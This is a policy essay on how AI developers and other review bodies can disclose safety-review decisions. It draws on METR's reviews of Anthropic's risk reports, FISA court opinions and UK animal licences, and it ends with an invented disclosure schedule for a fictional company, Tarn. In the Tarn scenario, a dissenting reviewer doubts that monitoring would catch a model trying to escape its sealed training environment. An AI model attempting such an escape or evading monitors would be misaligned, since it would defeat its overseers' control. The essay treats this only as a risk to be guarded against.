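Anthropic's right to veto a whole review was a bigger weakness than its right to redact. It still had this veto in October, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had made no redactions. For the two spring reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared.

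The checker also depends on the company for access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, although METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times. An independent body could choose the checker instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same article mentions that Claude had read about an incident that Anthropic redacted from the August report, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and can hardly count as an independent reader.

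### Full access for a few people

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to read this unpublished material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

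The US Congress has long used a similar method to oversee intelligence agencies. Members of its intelligence committees can learn about secret programmes and then question officials, cut budgets or change the law, none of which METR can do. But they may be unable to warn the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate committee, said that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant. The public learned two years later, from leaked documents, that the government was using the law to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

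METR's arrangement partly solves Wyden's problem, because METR can publish its overall conclusion even when it can't publish the evidence. A committee that reads the White House's AI framework could agree on a similar arrangement in advance, such as reserving the right to announce whether the criteria are clear and whether officials have followed them.

Each additional person who can read withheld material gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company has to consider the risk of theft when deciding how many outsiders should see an unfixed flaw, and so does a laboratory when deciding how many should see a detailed analysis of how someone could misuse a virus.

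### Redacted rulings from a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. It meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015, the law has required the government to review every opinion that contains a significant legal interpretation and to publish as much of the opinion as practicable. If national security requires withholding the whole opinion, the government must still publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation.

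People have learned important things from these opinions. In October 2018, for example, the court found that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were inadequate. A year later, the government published a redacted version of its opinion, which let readers follow the legal argument without learning whom the FBI was investigating.

The main weakness is that the executive branch, whose conduct the court reviews, decides which opinions are significant and which passages to remove. No outside reviewer like METR reads the full opinion and comments on the redactions. The rule also leaves out routine approvals that raise no new legal question.

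That limit might suit panels that review experiments or AI models. A panel could publish every decision that settles what one of its criteria means, even if it keeps the rest of its files closed. When reviewers first decide how much remaining risk is acceptable for a model at OpenAI's Critical level, their answer will affect later cases. Outsiders need that answer more than the details of the fifth similar approval.

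### Summaries without names

In Britain, anyone who wants to run an experiment that could cause live animals pain or distress needs a project licence from the Home Office. The applicant writes a plain-language summary of the project's aims, expected benefits, likely harm to the animals, and the number and species involved. The summary also has to explain why the work needs animals and how the researchers will limit suffering. The Home Office publishes the summary of each licensed project without naming the scientists or the institution. For some projects, including those with the most severe procedures, it later publishes an assessment of what the work achieved.

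Readers can therefore argue about whether a project is worth the suffering, and scientists face less danger from extremists, who have attacked animal researchers in Britain. But the summaries give the applicant's case for the project, which may differ from the Home Office's reasons for accepting it, and applicants have a reason to emphasise the benefits. Readers also can't easily compare a summary with the original. In 2008 the Court of Appeal upheld the Home Office's refusal to give an anti-vivisection group more information from several licences.

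Removing names works for British experiments on mice because many laboratories do similar ones. It would do little for research on making bird flu spread between ferrets, since a well-informed reader could guess the laboratory from the subject. So few companies train frontier models that a reader could guess the company too. Removing names could still protect individual reviewers, and a code name could protect a product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, refers to one of the models it covers only as "Model 2".

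A summary can also sound more certain than the full document. In the public version of that report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence matched its best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to two. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen the private version thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though they agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

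### Release after a delay

Delaying disclosure works well for secrets that expire, such as a launch date or a software flaw that users have since fixed. The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts after a delay, and the FDA long did the same with some of its refusal letters.

In AI, even a short delay can leave information out of date. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold concerned models that Anthropic had on 15 July. The public read about those doubts on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

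Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. METR was more confident in its March conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence for METR, but the people who approved the release didn't have it. So a delayed record should contain what the reviewers wrote at the time. METR did something similar in March and May, when it published its original reviews alongside versions that took account of Anthropic's changes.

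One way to make later edits detectable is to publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters calculated from its contents, on the day of the decision. In practice, nobody can reconstruct a long file from its hash, but changing even one letter of the file would produce a different hash. Years later, anyone with the full file could confirm that it was the original. To check a redacted copy, a reader would need a separate hash for each section or the help of someone who held the complete version. Nobody can tell from a hash whether a fact was left out of the file in the first place.

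### Why a count of four says so little

An annual count is the easiest record to publish, and the new pathogen review body might be able to meet its reporting duty with one. For example, its first report could list four reviews, with three proposals approved after changes and one refused, which is close to the HHS group's whole record from 2018 to 2024.

A reader might conclude that the panel refuses about a quarter of proposals. If decisions are independent and the panel's long-run refusal rate is *p*, the chance of exactly one refusal in four decisions is 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

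| Share of proposals the panel refuses in the long run | Chance of exactly one refusal in four reviews |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 5% |

This report could easily come from a panel that refuses one proposal in twenty or from one that refuses half. The standard 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from under 1% to about 81%. With 50 refusals in 200 reviews, it would run from roughly 19% to 32%. NIH supports about that much work with dangerous pathogens each year, so a count of decisions at that level would be much more informative.

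Even an exact refusal rate wouldn't show how strict a panel is. A strict panel may refuse nothing because scientists know its standards and send it only careful plans, while a lenient panel that receives reckless plans may refuse half of them. "Approved with changes" could mean that the panel removed the most dangerous virus from the study or only that it asked for one more training course.

The same report could still reveal which laboratory the panel had refused. If people know that four groups in the country do this work, and three of them have new grants in NIH's public database, the refused proposal probably came from the fourth. Statistical agencies often prevent this by hiding very small numbers or combining several years, but hiding small numbers would leave this report blank, and even several years of reviews might add up to only a handful. The public would learn far more from a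 few sentences about each decision than from totals this small, and those sentences might reveal little extra about the laboratory's identity.

### Approvals without refusals

Counts are more misleading if they leave out proposals that were refused or withdrawn. Suppose a company's reviewers consider ten training runs. They approve five and refuse two, and the engineers withdraw the other three after hearing that the reviewers will object. If the company lists only approvals, readers see five runs, all approved. Including the refusals lowers the approval rate to 71%, and including the withdrawals as well lowers it to 50%. If a second company approved all ten of its runs without changes, its list of approvals would look just as careful as the first company's.

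Leaving out a category can also make reviewers look too lenient, as it did with the surveillance court. From 1979 to 2012, the court received more than 33,900 applications for surveillance and rejected 11, or about 0.03%. Critics called it a rubber stamp. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reginald Walton, told senators that over three months, 24.4% of the matters submitted had changed substantially because of the court's questions or actions. The court may still have been too lenient, but the number of rejections was a poor measure of that because it left out these changes.

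Outside evaluations can have the same gap. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined, disliked what METR was finding and left. METR acknowledged this, and said it noted redactions explicitly only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

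A useful public list would include every plan that reached the reviewers and note whether any withdrawal came before or after they raised an objection. Engineers sometimes drop a plan because it is too expensive, and counting that as a safety success would mislead people. If the basic idea of a refused experiment is dangerous, the entry could give only the date and the criterion the experiment failed.

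### A disclosure schedule for an invented training run

Suppose a company called Tarn wants to train a frontier model that may turn out to be very good at hacking. In March, five reviewers approve the run four to one, on condition that engineers pause it halfway to test the model. The dissenter doubts that the monitoring would detect an attempt by the model to escape the sealed training environment. Tarn releases the model in November. The table shows one way to divide the record. The two years in it are counted from the decision.

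| Part of the record | At the decision | At release | Two years later | Closed for longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Date, and a hash of each section of the file | Date of the release review | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Subject | "A frontier training run", with a code name | Model's name and main abilities | Approximate computing power used | Model design and training methods |
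| Reviewers | Number, expertise and financial interests | Names | Nothing more | Names of people facing a specific threat |
| Criteria | All of them, without exact test thresholds | Any changes since March | The thresholds | Test questions still in use |
| Evidence | Types of test and who ran them | Main results, including bad ones | Risk analysis, with redactions | Working attacks, unfixed flaws, weapons knowledge |
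| Outcome | Approved with conditions | Whether Tarn met the conditions | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Conditions | The halfway pause, and safeguards in outline | Result of the halfway test | Fuller description | Monitoring settings still in use |
| Rationale | One page | Full reasons, with an estimate of the remaining risk | The reviewers' original text, with redactions | Passages that repeat closed evidence |
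| Dissent | The vote, and one sentence on the objection | The objection in general terms, and the majority's answer | The dissenter's own text, without a name | Details of any weakness that still exists |

If Tarn cancelled the release, it would never have to publish the material in the second column. The schedule therefore needs a deadline, such as twelve months after the decision, by which Tarn must publish that material even if there is no release. The same deadline would apply to a run that the reviewers refused.

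An outside checker with the complete file would publish a short note at each stage. The note would answer METR's four questions about the redactions and a fifth about whether Tarn had left out anything important without marking it. Tarn could remove secrets from the note but couldn't veto it, and the checker could disclose that Tarn had removed something. People on both sides would contest these choices:

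| Part of the record | Who verifies it | Objection from a supporter of secrecy | Objection from a supporter of full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Checker, from dated files | Rivals learn when a large run begins | The notice should come before the decision, so people can comment |
| Subject | Checker | The date and code name hint at the next launch | People should know the size of the run before it starts |
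| Reviewers | Checker, from signed declarations of interests | Named reviewers may face threats or lobbying | Outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest until November |
| Criteria | Checker, against the text the panel used | Even old thresholds could help a company game the tests | Nobody can judge a decision without the thresholds |
| Evidence | Checker, by sampling the original results | Results help rivals and thieves judge the model's value | Tarn will choose flattering results |
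| Outcome | Checker, from the signed decision | News of a refusal could frighten investors | Tarn could announce its approval too late for anyone to object |
| Conditions | Checker, from the training logs | An outline tells attackers what to expect | Experts need the settings to judge the safeguards |
| Rationale | Checker, against the original text | Reviewers will write for the public and hide their doubts | One page is too little while Tarn can still stop the run |
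| Dissent | The dissenter, who approves the summary | Reviewers will conform if the vote is public | Unnamed dissenters can't answer questions |

Tarn would prefer a checker it trusts with its secrets, while its critics would want a regulator or an independent body to appoint one. As a compromise, a regulator could keep a list of qualified checkers and assign one, with Tarn paying a fixed fee. Tarn could reject the regulator's choice only for a stated conflict of interest or security problem.

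Disputes would go to an adjudicator, perhaps a judge with technical advisers, who could read the whole file in private. Tarn could appeal within ten days if it thought a planned publication would reveal a secret. The checker could appeal if Tarn refused to publish something the schedule required, and the dissenter could appeal if the summary misrepresented the objection. Any member of the public could challenge a redaction. FOIA already gives the public that right for federal records, but none of the three state AI laws gives the public a clear way to challenge a company's redactions.

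Supporters of secrecy would object that rivals could use public appeals to search for Tarn's secrets. The adjudicator could limit this by accepting only one challenge to each redaction and applying the ruling to everyone. Supporters of full disclosure would object that the appeals cover only publication, so someone who read the reasons and found them reckless still couldn't stop the training run. They would need a separate right to challenge the approval itself, which would be of little use unless Tarn published its reasons before training began.
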